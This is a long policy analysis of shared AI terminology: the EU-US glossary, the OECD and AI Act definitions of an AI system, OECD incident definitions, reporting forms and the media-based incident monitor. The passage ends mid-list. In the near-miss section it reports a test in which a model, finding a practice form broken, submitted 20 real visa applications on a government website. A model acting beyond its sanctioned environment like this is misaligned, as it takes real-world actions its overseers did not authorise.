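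The tracker and the interoperable tests had made little progress by the sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* reports the new edition of the glossary, a research alliance, and a dialogue between the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, and the EU's AI Office, but does not mention a tracker. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's lead on digital policy, described benchmarks and shared methods as future work. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the results but said that "more work must be done to create meaningful progress".

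### How the experts made the glossary

The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation between the EU and the United States. They then looked for existing definitions in official documents, standards and academic work, and arranged the terms in five groups: the AI life cycle, measurement, technical attributes, governance and trustworthiness.

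The entries in the first edition have columns for an EU definition, a US definition and a final definition, with their sources, although many entries lack either the EU or the US definition. Where both are present, readers can compare them with the final definition to see what each side gave up. The two sides had no difference to settle on "profiling", since both columns contain the same text from the EU's data protection law.

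Many entries involved no negotiation. About a third have a US definition and no EU one, and the experts mostly adopted the US text for these. The five general terms for testing, including "evaluation" and "verification", all come from the US National Security Commission on AI. Only two of the 65 entries, "standard" and "auditability", are in the group on governance.

When both sides had a definition, the experts sometimes merged two different ideas. The EU column defined "adversarial machine learning" as an input designed to fool a model, while the US column defined it as the study of how to resist such attacks. The final version combined the two. In the second edition, the experts defined the term only as a field of study.

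That edition followed a public consultation from 27 October to 24 November 2023, which drew 34 contributions. The experts amended 24 terms and added 13, nine after outside suggestions and four from the list of pending terms. Some changes were clear improvements. For example, the new definition of large language models no longer divides them into "generative or discriminatory", a division in which the usual technical word would have been "discriminative".

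Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council took this as evidence of an "emerging consensus" on them. That reading is generous, because with so few contributions, the silence could equally mean that people weren't interested in how the glossary defined terms such as "scalability".

The second edition is also awkward to use. It includes only the new and amended definitions, so a reader who wants "safety" or "accountability" has to look in the first. It lists "deep learning" as amended but gives no new definition.

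### Safety, trustworthy AI and bias

For **safety**, the EU column used a 2016 definition by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues that focused on preventing accidents in machine learning. Accidents here meant unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from mistakes such as giving a system the wrong objective. The US column used an international ISO/IEC specification, under which an AI system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The final definition repeats the US column word for word.

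Choosing the ISO/IEC wording widened the definition to include systems that become dangerous because someone attacks them or fails to maintain them. The accident definition covers only errors in design or training. But the choice also narrowed the definition, because the ISO/IEC list of what needs protection does not include rights, whereas the accident definition leaves "harmful" open. For example, hiring software trained to predict who will stay longest in a job might learn to reject older applicants. This could count as a safety problem under the EU's original column, but it probably does not under the agreed definition, although the AI Act requires providers to manage such risks alongside risks to health and safety.

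For **trustworthy AI**, the experts kept both the EU and US definitions, one after the other. The EU definition, written by an expert group that advised the Commission, requires AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The US definition, from NIST's framework, lists characteristics such as "valid and reliable", "explainable and interpretable" and "privacy-enhanced". The glossary's second edition adds a sentence on human rights and democratic values.

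The definition of trustworthy AI combines the EU's three conditions with NIST's characteristics. Neither side had to give anything up, but the definition is hard to apply. It does not specify whether a system must meet the EU's conditions, have all of NIST's characteristics, or both, so a company could quote whichever half suited it. The word "lawful" also makes the answer depend on the country. Hiring software could comply with every applicable law in one US state but break anti-discrimination law in France.

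The definitions of bias changed most between editions. In the first edition, the entry for "AI (or algorithmic) bias" defined "harmful AI bias" as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, while a separate entry for "harmful bias" dealt mainly with conscious and unconscious prejudice in people. The second edition defined bias as "differential treatment of different groups" by an AI system, which may be harmless, and harmful bias as bias with negative effects such as unfair outcomes.

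The new version separates measuring a difference in treatment from judging whether it is harmful. Hiring software might wrongly reject 3 per cent of qualified applicants over fifty and 2 per cent of younger ones. Under the second edition, the software is biased because it treats the two groups differently, and people can then argue about whether a difference of one percentage point is harmful. Software that offers larger text to applicants with poor eyesight also treats groups differently, but few would call that harmful. The first edition would not have counted the larger text as bias, because it is neither an error nor unfair.

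The experts were less careful with the related term "discrimination", which they now define as differential treatment based on factors such as ethnicity, culture or religion. According to the EU column in the first edition, non-discrimination law protects people in *comparable situations* from *less favourable* treatment. The agreed definition omits both conditions, so it covers much that the law allows and is hard to distinguish from the new definition of bias.

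### The 41 pending terms

Annex A of the first edition lists 41 terms that the experts did not define, because legislation or another official process was already fixing their meaning. They include:

- **roles**: provider, developer, importer, distributor, operator, user
- **events and dangers**: risk, harm, incident, misuse, substantial modification
- **duties and remedies**: fundamental rights impact assessment, documentation, instructions for use, recall
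- **the technology itself**: artificial intelligence, generative AI, foundation models, training data

The list of pending terms has some oddities. It includes "validation", although the same document defines that term and has a separate entry for "model validation". "Fundamental rights impact assessment", the name of a duty in the AI Act, is also pending, although "human rights impact assessment" has a definition.

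In the consultation, the experts removed comments on pending terms before reviewing the rest. They then included four of the pending terms in the second edition: "AI system", "life cycle", "training data" and "deep fake". The first is only a near match, because the pending list had "artificial intelligence" instead of "AI system". The first two entries come from the OECD and the other two from the AI Act. The experts did not explain why they left out the remaining 37 pending terms.

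Those 37 include most of the words a company needs to work out its legal duties. A Canadian seller of hiring software with a customer in Lyon has to know whether it is a provider, whether a fault counts as an incident, whether anyone has suffered harm, and whether its next update is a substantial modification. The glossary defines "chatbot" and "big data" but is no help with these questions.

According to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, the list of terms was never meant to bring about "complete harmonisation or total alignment" of EU and US law, and the experts left out terms under debate to avoid interfering with legislation. In May 2023 this was a good reason. Jeanmaire reports that the US government had been pushing for a narrower definition of AI systems in the EU's AI Act, and that a paper sent to EU capitals was seen as an attempt to weaken the Act's rules on general-purpose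 AI. If American officials had then helped to write a joint definition of "provider" or "risk", it would have looked like further lobbying on the Act.

By April 2024 there was less reason to leave out "risk" and "provider". The European Parliament had adopted the AI Act in March, and the experts cited that text as their source for "deep fake" and "training data". The same article of the Act defines "risk" and "provider", so the experts could have copied those definitions too, or printed them next to the American usage. Even a note that the two sides still disagreed about "risk" would have warned readers that the word has two meanings.

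The glossary was supposed to bring legal certainty and lower compliance costs. These also depend mainly on terms such as "provider", "incident" and "risk", because their definitions determine who has which obligations. A shared definition of "neural network" helps engineers talk to each other, but it is unlikely to save a company a second conformity assessment.

### After January 2025

The TTC's work on AI appears to have stopped after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had predicted in Leuven that collaboration between the US institute and the AI Office would get stronger under the TTC's lead. But the TTC was easy to drop because it rested on no treaty, its commitments were not binding, and it depended on ministers wanting to meet. Jeanmaire had linked this flexible form partly to the strain on relations during Trump's first term.

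The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) glossary is still available from the Commission, but the clearest example of its official use dates from before the change of government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, included a *Glossary of Terms* (2024) in its report on AI accountability. NTIA described its definition of accountability as closest to the TTC's, which it preferred to the OECD's because the OECD separates accountability from responsibility, while the TTC treats responsibility as part of accountability. The Software & Information Industry Association, a US trade body, had also endorsed the TTC definition in its comments to NTIA.

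However, NTIA used the glossary as only one of several sources for definitions, even though the agency is in the same department as NIST. For "trustworthy AI", it cited NIST's framework and a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, although the joint definition had existed for ten months. For "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, it used the definition in an executive order. Its stated policy was to use existing US government "or other consensus definitions".

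### The "Super Intelligence" order

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change applies to their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

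The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as whatever an existing US statute calls artificial intelligence, so for now only the term is new. The statute covers any "machine-based system" that pursues goals set by people and whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a real or virtual environment. Spam filters meet this definition. But AI companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so a European official who reads a US policy on SI could badly misjudge what it covers.

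The meaning may change as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which would put the deadline at 28 November. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now but that the new vocabulary creates work for companies' AI governance programmes. As long as SI means exactly what the statute means by AI, a company can swap one term for the other. If a new definition had a different scope, the company would have to check which of its systems each term covers.

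Americans have not adopted the new term uniformly either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly adopted the new term, but Giella found both terms on their websites. The State Department, for example, describes its Pax Silica initiative on the AI supply chain as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page.

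NIST's pages show the same mixture of "AI" and "SI". In 2023, the EU and US said their common understanding was based on the term "trustworthy AI", and NIST supplied the American half of its definition. NIST now describes its catalogue of metrics as supporting "trustworthy SI" and places it in the "SI Resource Center", which it still abbreviates as AIRC. It has kept the names "AI Metrics" and "AI RMF", the latter for its risk framework.

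## The OECD definition of an AI system and its spread into law

The glossary took its definition of "AI system" from the OECD, and legislators in several countries have done the same. The OECD first adopted the definition in May 2019, in a non-binding recommendation on AI, and its members approved a revised version on 8 November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI use almost the same words.

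### What the OECD changed in 2023

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "machine-based system" | Unchanged | As OECD 2023 |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | Makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 |
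| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in adaptiveness after deployment | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

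The 2019 text described a system's objectives as defined by people. The OECD changed this because objectives can also be implicit. For example, developers may program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules without programming in the purpose of those rules, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT's objectives came partly from imitating human writing and partly from human feedback.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, includes the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell's critique of the new text. She finds the phrase "implicit objectives" unclear and objects that the definition now leaves out the people who build AI systems. The omission matters less in the AI Act, which identifies the responsible people separately, as providers and deployers.

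The most important new word is "infers". The OECD says a system infers when it runs an input through one or more models to compute an output, as when software turns a photo's pixels into a label. The input can include rules as well as data. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real.

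The sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness describes how AI systems differ. Some work more independently than others, and some, such as recommendation software that adjusts to a person's tastes, keep changing after release. The OECD rewrote the 2019 phrase on autonomy because readers could take it to mean that a single system's independence rises and falls.

### Article 3(1) and the Council of Europe convention

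The EU kept the phrase on autonomy that the OECD had dropped and moved autonomy into the main sentence of the definition, which makes autonomy a condition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), issued in final form on 29 July 2025, confirm that a system without autonomy is not an AI system under the AI Act.

In practice, the autonomy condition excludes very little. Software that waits for someone to type in data but produces the output by itself has enough autonomy. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act says only that a system "may exhibit" it. "Machine-based" covers every kind of computer, including quantum and biological ones. Only the capability to infer, which the Commission calls "indispensable", is left to separate AI from other software.

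The Council of Europe convention's definition follows the OECD's 2023 text almost exactly, except that it uses "may" instead of "can" in describing how outputs influence an environment. An academic commentary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the convention's definition as aligned with the AI Act's.

The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report on the convention that the drafters wanted to harmonise terminology so that countries could apply different AI agreements coherently. It contrasts AI with simpler software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons", a phrase that also appears in recital 12 of the AI Act's preamble. Countries that join the convention may make its definition more precise in their own law without limiting the definition's scope.

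### Which laws use it

The definition in South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, mixes the OECD's 2019 and 2023 versions. The enacted text is translated in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The definition uses "infers" and "adaptability", which resemble the 2023 wording, along with "given objective" and "real" environment from the 2019 version. It does not mention content.

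South Korean law also requires an AI system to be "AI-based", and defines AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. A Korean court may therefore have to decide whether a program imitates a human ability, a question that does not arise under the OECD definition. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, criticises the Korean definition as too broad and proposes limiting it to systems that create new problems for governance.

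Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 also defines the technology it covers by reference to human abilities. It applies to "AI-related technology", meaning technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement, and the information systems that use it. Yet the OECD had named Japan and the EU as places where it hoped the 2023 revision would align definitions.

US federal law still uses the OECD's 2019 wording, which Congress adopted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Code (2024) retains the phrase "human-defined objectives". Congress added three functions to the definition: perceiving an environment, turning those perceptions into models, and using the models to formulate options. The Super Intelligence order relies on this statute.

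Congress wrote a second federal definition, also in use, for the Department of Defense in 2018. It has five alternatives, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". Adams and colleagues report that the White House budget office referred to the definition in a 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI.

*AI Policy Defined*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the OECD's definition as the baseline for nearly all US state bills. In 2024, Colorado enacted a law that used the 2023 wording without the part on autonomy and adaptiveness, but it repealed the law in 2026.

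Colorado's replacement law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers "automated decision-making technology" instead. *State AI Regulatory Landscape Continues to Evolve with Passage of New Laws* (2026), an overview by the law firm O'Melveny, describes this as technology that processes personal data and computes outputs, such as scores or rankings, that help someone make a decision about an individual. The definition no longer depends on whether the technology "infers". The Canadian federal government's directive on automated decisions similarly covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, and it lists regression and rule-based systems as examples.

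### Four hard cases

The OECD and the Commission read "infers" differently. In the OECD's explanation, inference happens when a system in use turns an input into an output. The Commission adopts the distinction between building and using a system from the OECD's explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024), but it reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, in which developers must have used an AI technique, either machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge. The Commission also excludes some software that infers, because it considers the software too simple.

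To see the difference, take a lender that scores applicants with this invented formula:

score = 600 + 2 × (years in current job) − 40 × (missed payments)

An applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments scores 530. The lender rejects anyone below 550.

Suppose the lender found the numbers 600, 2 and 40 by linear regression, which picks the values that best fit the records of past borrowers. Under the OECD's explanation, the formula is a model that turns an input into an output, so the software is an AI system.

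The European Commission counts learning from examples with known outcomes as an AI technique, and gives fraud detection as an example. But it also excludes systems that improve or speed up well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Many years of use can be a sign that a system falls under this exclusion.

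That passage could exclude regression itself, or only tools that make regression calculations faster. Lenders have used regression for decades, so they have reason to prefer the first reading. The second fits the Act better, because Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Under the first reading, a lender could avoid the high-risk duties by choosing regression, even if it treated applicants as unfairly as a newer method.

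If an experienced loan officer had chosen the same three numbers, each applicant's score would be unchanged, but the formula would consist of rules that a person defined, and Recital 12 excludes such software. A more elaborate set of rules might still count as AI, since the Commission includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied. A lending program that first concludes that an applicant is unreliable, and then concludes from this that the applicant needs a guarantor, works in much the same way.

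The guidelines apply this distinction inconsistently. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. They also later mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining why these do not count as AI.

Critics had objected to the first version of the Commission's guidelines in February 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called them unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on a legal blog, found no obvious logic behind the examples and thought the Commission had magnified the contradictions in recital 12. The final version did not resolve these contradictions.

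A shop that sold 40, 50 and 60 umbrellas in the last three weeks could use a spreadsheet to forecast next week's sales. Taking the average gives 50, and extending the trend gives 70. The Commission excludes both ordinary spreadsheet software and sales forecasts based on an average. The trend line is a small linear regression, so it raises the same doubt as the credit score, though with much less at stake.

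The OECD's text contains no exception for simple methods. Mitchell points out that the definition covers traditional weather forecasting with physics equations, which people generally do not consider AI. The Commission, by contrast, excludes even weather models that use machine learning to speed up the physics calculations.

Chatbots that run on large language models clearly meet both the OECD's definition and the AI Act's. It is less clear that they meet the definition in the US federal statute, because it mentions neither content nor implicit objectives. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, argues that the statute still covers generative AI, since generating text relies on prediction. A chatbot that only matches keywords to scripted replies, like ELIZA in the 1960s, probably falls outside the AI Act because people wrote all of its rules.

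### Why governments agreed on this term

Timing helped the OECD definition spread into law. In 2023, the EU was finishing the AI Act and the Council of Europe was negotiating its convention. The OECD urgently updated its definition before completing a wider review of its AI principles, partly to align it with work in the EU and Japan. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the OECD expected the EU to use the new text. Legislators therefore had a recent definition of an AI system to copy when they needed one, whereas for "risk" they had two established definitions to choose from.

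Many governments also took part in more than one of these processes. The EU and the United States had both backed the OECD's 2019 recommendation. The Commission, which had proposed the AI Act, represented the EU in the negotiations on the convention, and the United States, Japan and Canada joined as observers. Officials on both sides therefore already knew the OECD's text, although this did not guarantee agreement. The US government had pushed for a narrower definition in the AI Act.

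The definition has probably spread mainly because it commits governments to so little. It determines which systems a law can cover, and each legislature then decides which of those to regulate and how. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU's AI Act. South Korea reserves some of its duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes software for loan assessments. A government that dislikes regulation can accept a broad definition of AI and still impose almost no duties. It has less freedom with a term such as "serious incident", because a broader definition increases what companies have to report.

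### The lack of a common interpreter

Countries may come to read the shared words differently, because no single body interprets them. The OECD has no court, and it wrote its definition for its own recommendation. The Council of Europe's explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, and the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* states that the Commission will update them in light of experience, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means, and courts in South Korea or Colorado do not have to follow it.

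The differences over regression and expert systems support this objection. They could also cause trouble for the EU, which has signed the convention. If the EU's court accepted a broad exclusion for regression, other parties to the convention could argue that the EU had narrowed the shared definition. The EU could reply that the convention's drafters also meant to exclude simpler traditional software.

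Some cross-referencing may slow the drift. The Commission cites the OECD's memorandum and argues that its reading of inference is compatible with ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, draws on the OECD's memorandum and the Commission's guidelines. But these documents help only where they agree, and they do not settle whether the lender's formula counts as an AI system.

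From January 2027, a lender in Denver that relies on the formula for its decisions will have to tell applicants that it does, whether a regression or a loan officer produced the numbers. A company in Lyon that sells the same software will first have to determine whether the software counts as AI.

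## The OECD incident definitions and common reporting form

The OECD published definitions of "AI incident" and several related terms in May 2024, and a reporting form with 29 fields in March 2025. Both are voluntary, but the European Commission wants incident reporting under the AI Act to align with them "wherever possible".

### From hazard to disaster

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates harm that has happened from harm that could plausibly happen, and grades each by severity. The examples in this table are invented.

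| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | A software update would rank applicants with career breaks lower, but nobody has used it yet |
| Serious AI hazard | One that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster | The same update is about to reach every large employer in the country |
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm | Hiring software rejects one applicant because of age |
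| Serious AI incident | The same, but with a death or another serious harm | The software rejects thousands of older applicants over several years |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | An AI fault leaves a region without power and water for weeks |

All five terms depend on the same four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health
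- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation belong here
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial losses counted as harm to property

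This is a very broad list. Deliberate misuse counts, and so does harm during development, so a company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may cause an AI incident before it releases anything. (An annex to the paper also uses "harm" for potential harm, but the definitions keep the two apart.)

The definitions do not specify how severe a harm must be to count as "serious". Perset and Aranda say this depends on context and that each jurisdiction may decide differently. Two countries could therefore adopt the OECD's wording in full and still disagree about which of the hiring cases in the table is serious.

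### How the AI Act's "serious incident" differs

Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious AI incident with the draft AI Act, so the two have the same structure.

| Element | OECD, serious AI incident | AI Act, Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
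| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its "management and operation" | Serious and irreversible disruption of its "management or operation" |
| Rights | A serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of law protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Any infringement of obligations under EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

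The Act covers more rights violations than the OECD definition, because it does not require the breach to be serious. The Commission's draft guidance would make the Act stricter than the OECD's wording by requiring significant interference "on a large scale". If police software misidentified a man who then spent a month in jail, the OECD definition would plausibly treat this as a serious AI incident, but the draft guidance probably would not, because only one person was detained.

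The OECD refers to "applicable law", which includes national law, while the Act refers only to EU law. This difference matters more than the OECD's mention of labour and intellectual property rights, since the EU's Charter also protects fair working conditions and intellectual property.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act has no equivalent to the OECD's category of harm to communities. If AI-generated rumours set two ethnic groups in a town against each other, that could be a serious AI incident under the OECD definition even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Under the Act, someone would first have to identify an EU obligation that the system had infringed.

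The difference between "and" and "or" in the table is probably an accident. The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 also had "and", and the OECD kept it. Under a literal reading, an AI fault that stops the trains but does not disrupt the railway's management would meet the Act's definition but not the OECD's.

### Near misses

Article 73 does not cover near misses, which the OECD counts as hazards, because a serious incident requires actual harm.

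Under the European Commission's reading of Article 73, a near miss is not reportable even if it occurs in several countries at once. The article mentions "widespread infringements", which the Act defines to include conduct that is merely "likely to harm" people's collective interests, but the Commission reads it as covering them only when they are also serious incidents.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The OECD's definition of a hazard would cover this if the applications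 could plausibly have led to harm, for instance by disrupting the visa service. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not cover it, because none of the listed harms occurred and because a model under test is not a high-risk system on the EU market.

Other industries treat near misses as a main source of safety information. Aviation rules, for example, require no-blame investigations of near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026.

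### How the OECD chose 29 fields

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its product recalls portal, its AI incidents monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative.

The OECD kept the 10 "recurrent" criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 "complementary" ones that it considered essential. The recurrence test is weaker than it sounds because three of the four sources are the OECD's own, so a criterion could pass without appearing in the outside source.

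| Dimension | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata, such as title and date | 14 | 9 |
| Details of the harm | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet, such as who was affected | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context, such as the industry | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information, such as action taken | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **88** | **29** |

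The largest cuts were to technical information. The form keeps only four of 25 criteria on data and models. These cover whether the incident is linked to the training data, to the model or to several AI systems interacting, and what usage rights apply. This keeps the form short enough for people outside the industry, but a developer reading a completed report may not learn enough to find the same flaw in its own product. Perset and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to ask people with privileged access for more information about causes.

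### What a valid report can leave out

Only seven fields are mandatory. This invented report fills in all of them:

| Mandatory field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hiring software rejected older applicants |
| Description | An employer's software turned down qualified people over fifty because of their age |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | A rejected applicant, with an email address |
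| Supporting material | A copy of the rejection letter |
| Severity, from hazard to disaster | Incident |
| Type of harm | Human or fundamental rights |

The report omits the date, the country, the name and version of the software, and the organisations that developed and used it, because all of these are optional. A regulator in another country could not check whether employers there use the same software. If a second report like this arrived, nobody could tell whether it described the same incident.

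Leaving the software's name optional makes sense because Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows which product the employer used. But the applicant almost certainly knows the approximate date and the country, which is one of the 10 recurrent criteria. Supporting material, which is mandatory, may be much harder for an applicant to obtain.

Authorities that adopt the form can make more fields mandatory. They could also require an answer in a field but accept "unknown", which would get more information from companies without excluding members of the public.

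### The incidents monitor

The OECD planned to test the form through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public website that has tracked AI incidents in the news since 2023. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process in September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and tags the events that involve AI.
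2. A small language model filters out events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one checks the rest against the OECD's definitions.
3. The models also classify each article separately. If most articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model uses up to three articles to write a summary and fill in details such as the country, harm type and severity.
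5. The system compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges those that a model judges to belong together.

By late October 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards. Some of the classifications are strange. AIM lists Barclays' plan to cut 5,000 jobs, mainly because of AI, as an incident. It also lists Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an incident, although the AI systems were among the targets and did not cause the damage. The discovery of security flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, appears at least three times within two days, once as a hazard and twice as an incident.

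The total is a poor measure of how much harm AI causes. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports, and it acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that the media probably cover only a small subset of incidents. A faulty update that a company quietly fixes, for example, will almost never appear.

AIM is better evidence of what journalists write about than of how often incidents occur. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it to study coverage, sorting the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracking how each theme's share changes over time.

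Public submissions could fill some of the gaps, but they do not appear to have begun. The OECD was still developing them in September 2025, and in October 2026 it labelled AIM a beta version of an "automated media discourse monitor". The planned test of the form with real submitters has therefore probably not happened.

### Who has adopted the form

No national authority appears to have adopted the OECD's form. The main body to take it up so far is ISO/IEC. According to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the OECD asked ISO/IEC's AI committee in spring 2025 to turn the form into an international standard, and the committee agreed. By May 2026 the working draft had 36 fields. Garris, who edits the draft, wants it to remain backward compatible with the 29 fields in the OECD's form. The target date for the finished standard is October 2027.

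However, the draft defines an AI incident more broadly than the OECD does, as an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. The faulty update that nobody used is therefore an incident under the ISO/IEC draft but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. If the final standard keeps this definition, a country that uses it will report more incidents than one that uses the OECD's, even if the same events happen in both.

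The draft also doesn't specify who must report, when, or to whom. A government that adopts the standard in full will still have to set those rules itself.

The United States may use some of the OECD's fields indirectly. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a presentation on planned guidance for responding to incidents, lists ISO/IEC 25870 among existing resources. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Whether that process will use the OECD's fields is unknown.

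### The Commission's template, field by field

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) names the OECD form as an initiative the EU seeks to align with. The template, the Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), shares much with the OECD form on harm but little on most other subjects.

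| Information | OECD form | Commission's draft template |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Mandatory | No field |
| Description | Mandatory | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause |
| AI's role | Mandatory; six categories and "other" | Free text; root causes in the final report |
| Submitter | Mandatory; anyone | Provider, deployer, authorised representative or other |
| Supporting material | Mandatory | No field |
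| Severity | Mandatory; hazard to disaster | No scale |
| Type of harm | Mandatory; seven types and "other" | Seven types and "all other reportable incidents" |
| Date | Optional; first known occurrence | Incident, detection, awareness that it was reportable, and submission |
| Country | Optional | The authority for the country where the incident occurred |
| AI system | Optional; name and version | Name, purpose, model, software version, serial number and EU database number |
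| Developer or deployer | Optional; name | Provider's name, address and contact person |
| Scale of harm | Optional; deaths, injuries, losses, people affected | Estimated number of users affected |
| Who was affected | Optional; groups such as workers or children | No field |
| Training data, autonomy, interacting systems | Optional | No fields |
| Response | Optional; action taken | Action taken, further investigation, review of the risk assessment |
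| Reports under other laws | No field | Recipient and law |

A provider could produce most of an OECD report from a completed EU template by adding a title and supporting documents and choosing a severity level. A provider could rarely complete the EU template from an OECD report, because a minimal OECD report would not even show which authority should receive the filing.

The template is weakest at describing the people harmed. It has a field for the number of "users" affected, but the users of hiring software are recruiters. If three recruiters used software that wrongly rejected 100 applicants, a provider could truthfully enter "3". The template also has no field for the applicants' age, sex or ethnicity, although discrimination in recruitment is one of the Commission's own examples of a reportable incident. The provider would have to put these facts in the general description, where authorities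 cannot easily compare them across reports.

The Commission appears to have started from a form for physical products. Some fields, such as "manufacturer awareness date" and "lot/batch number", make little sense for software that customers rent online.

### A stress test on ten incidents

A good form is of little use if the criteria for reporting miss the incidents that matter. Gomez and colleagues examined this problem by designing their own criteria and applying them to ten documented cases. Their aim was to decide which incidents need an international response, so this was not a direct test of the OECD's definitions or Article 73. They asked the following about each case:

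1. Did AI help cause it?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
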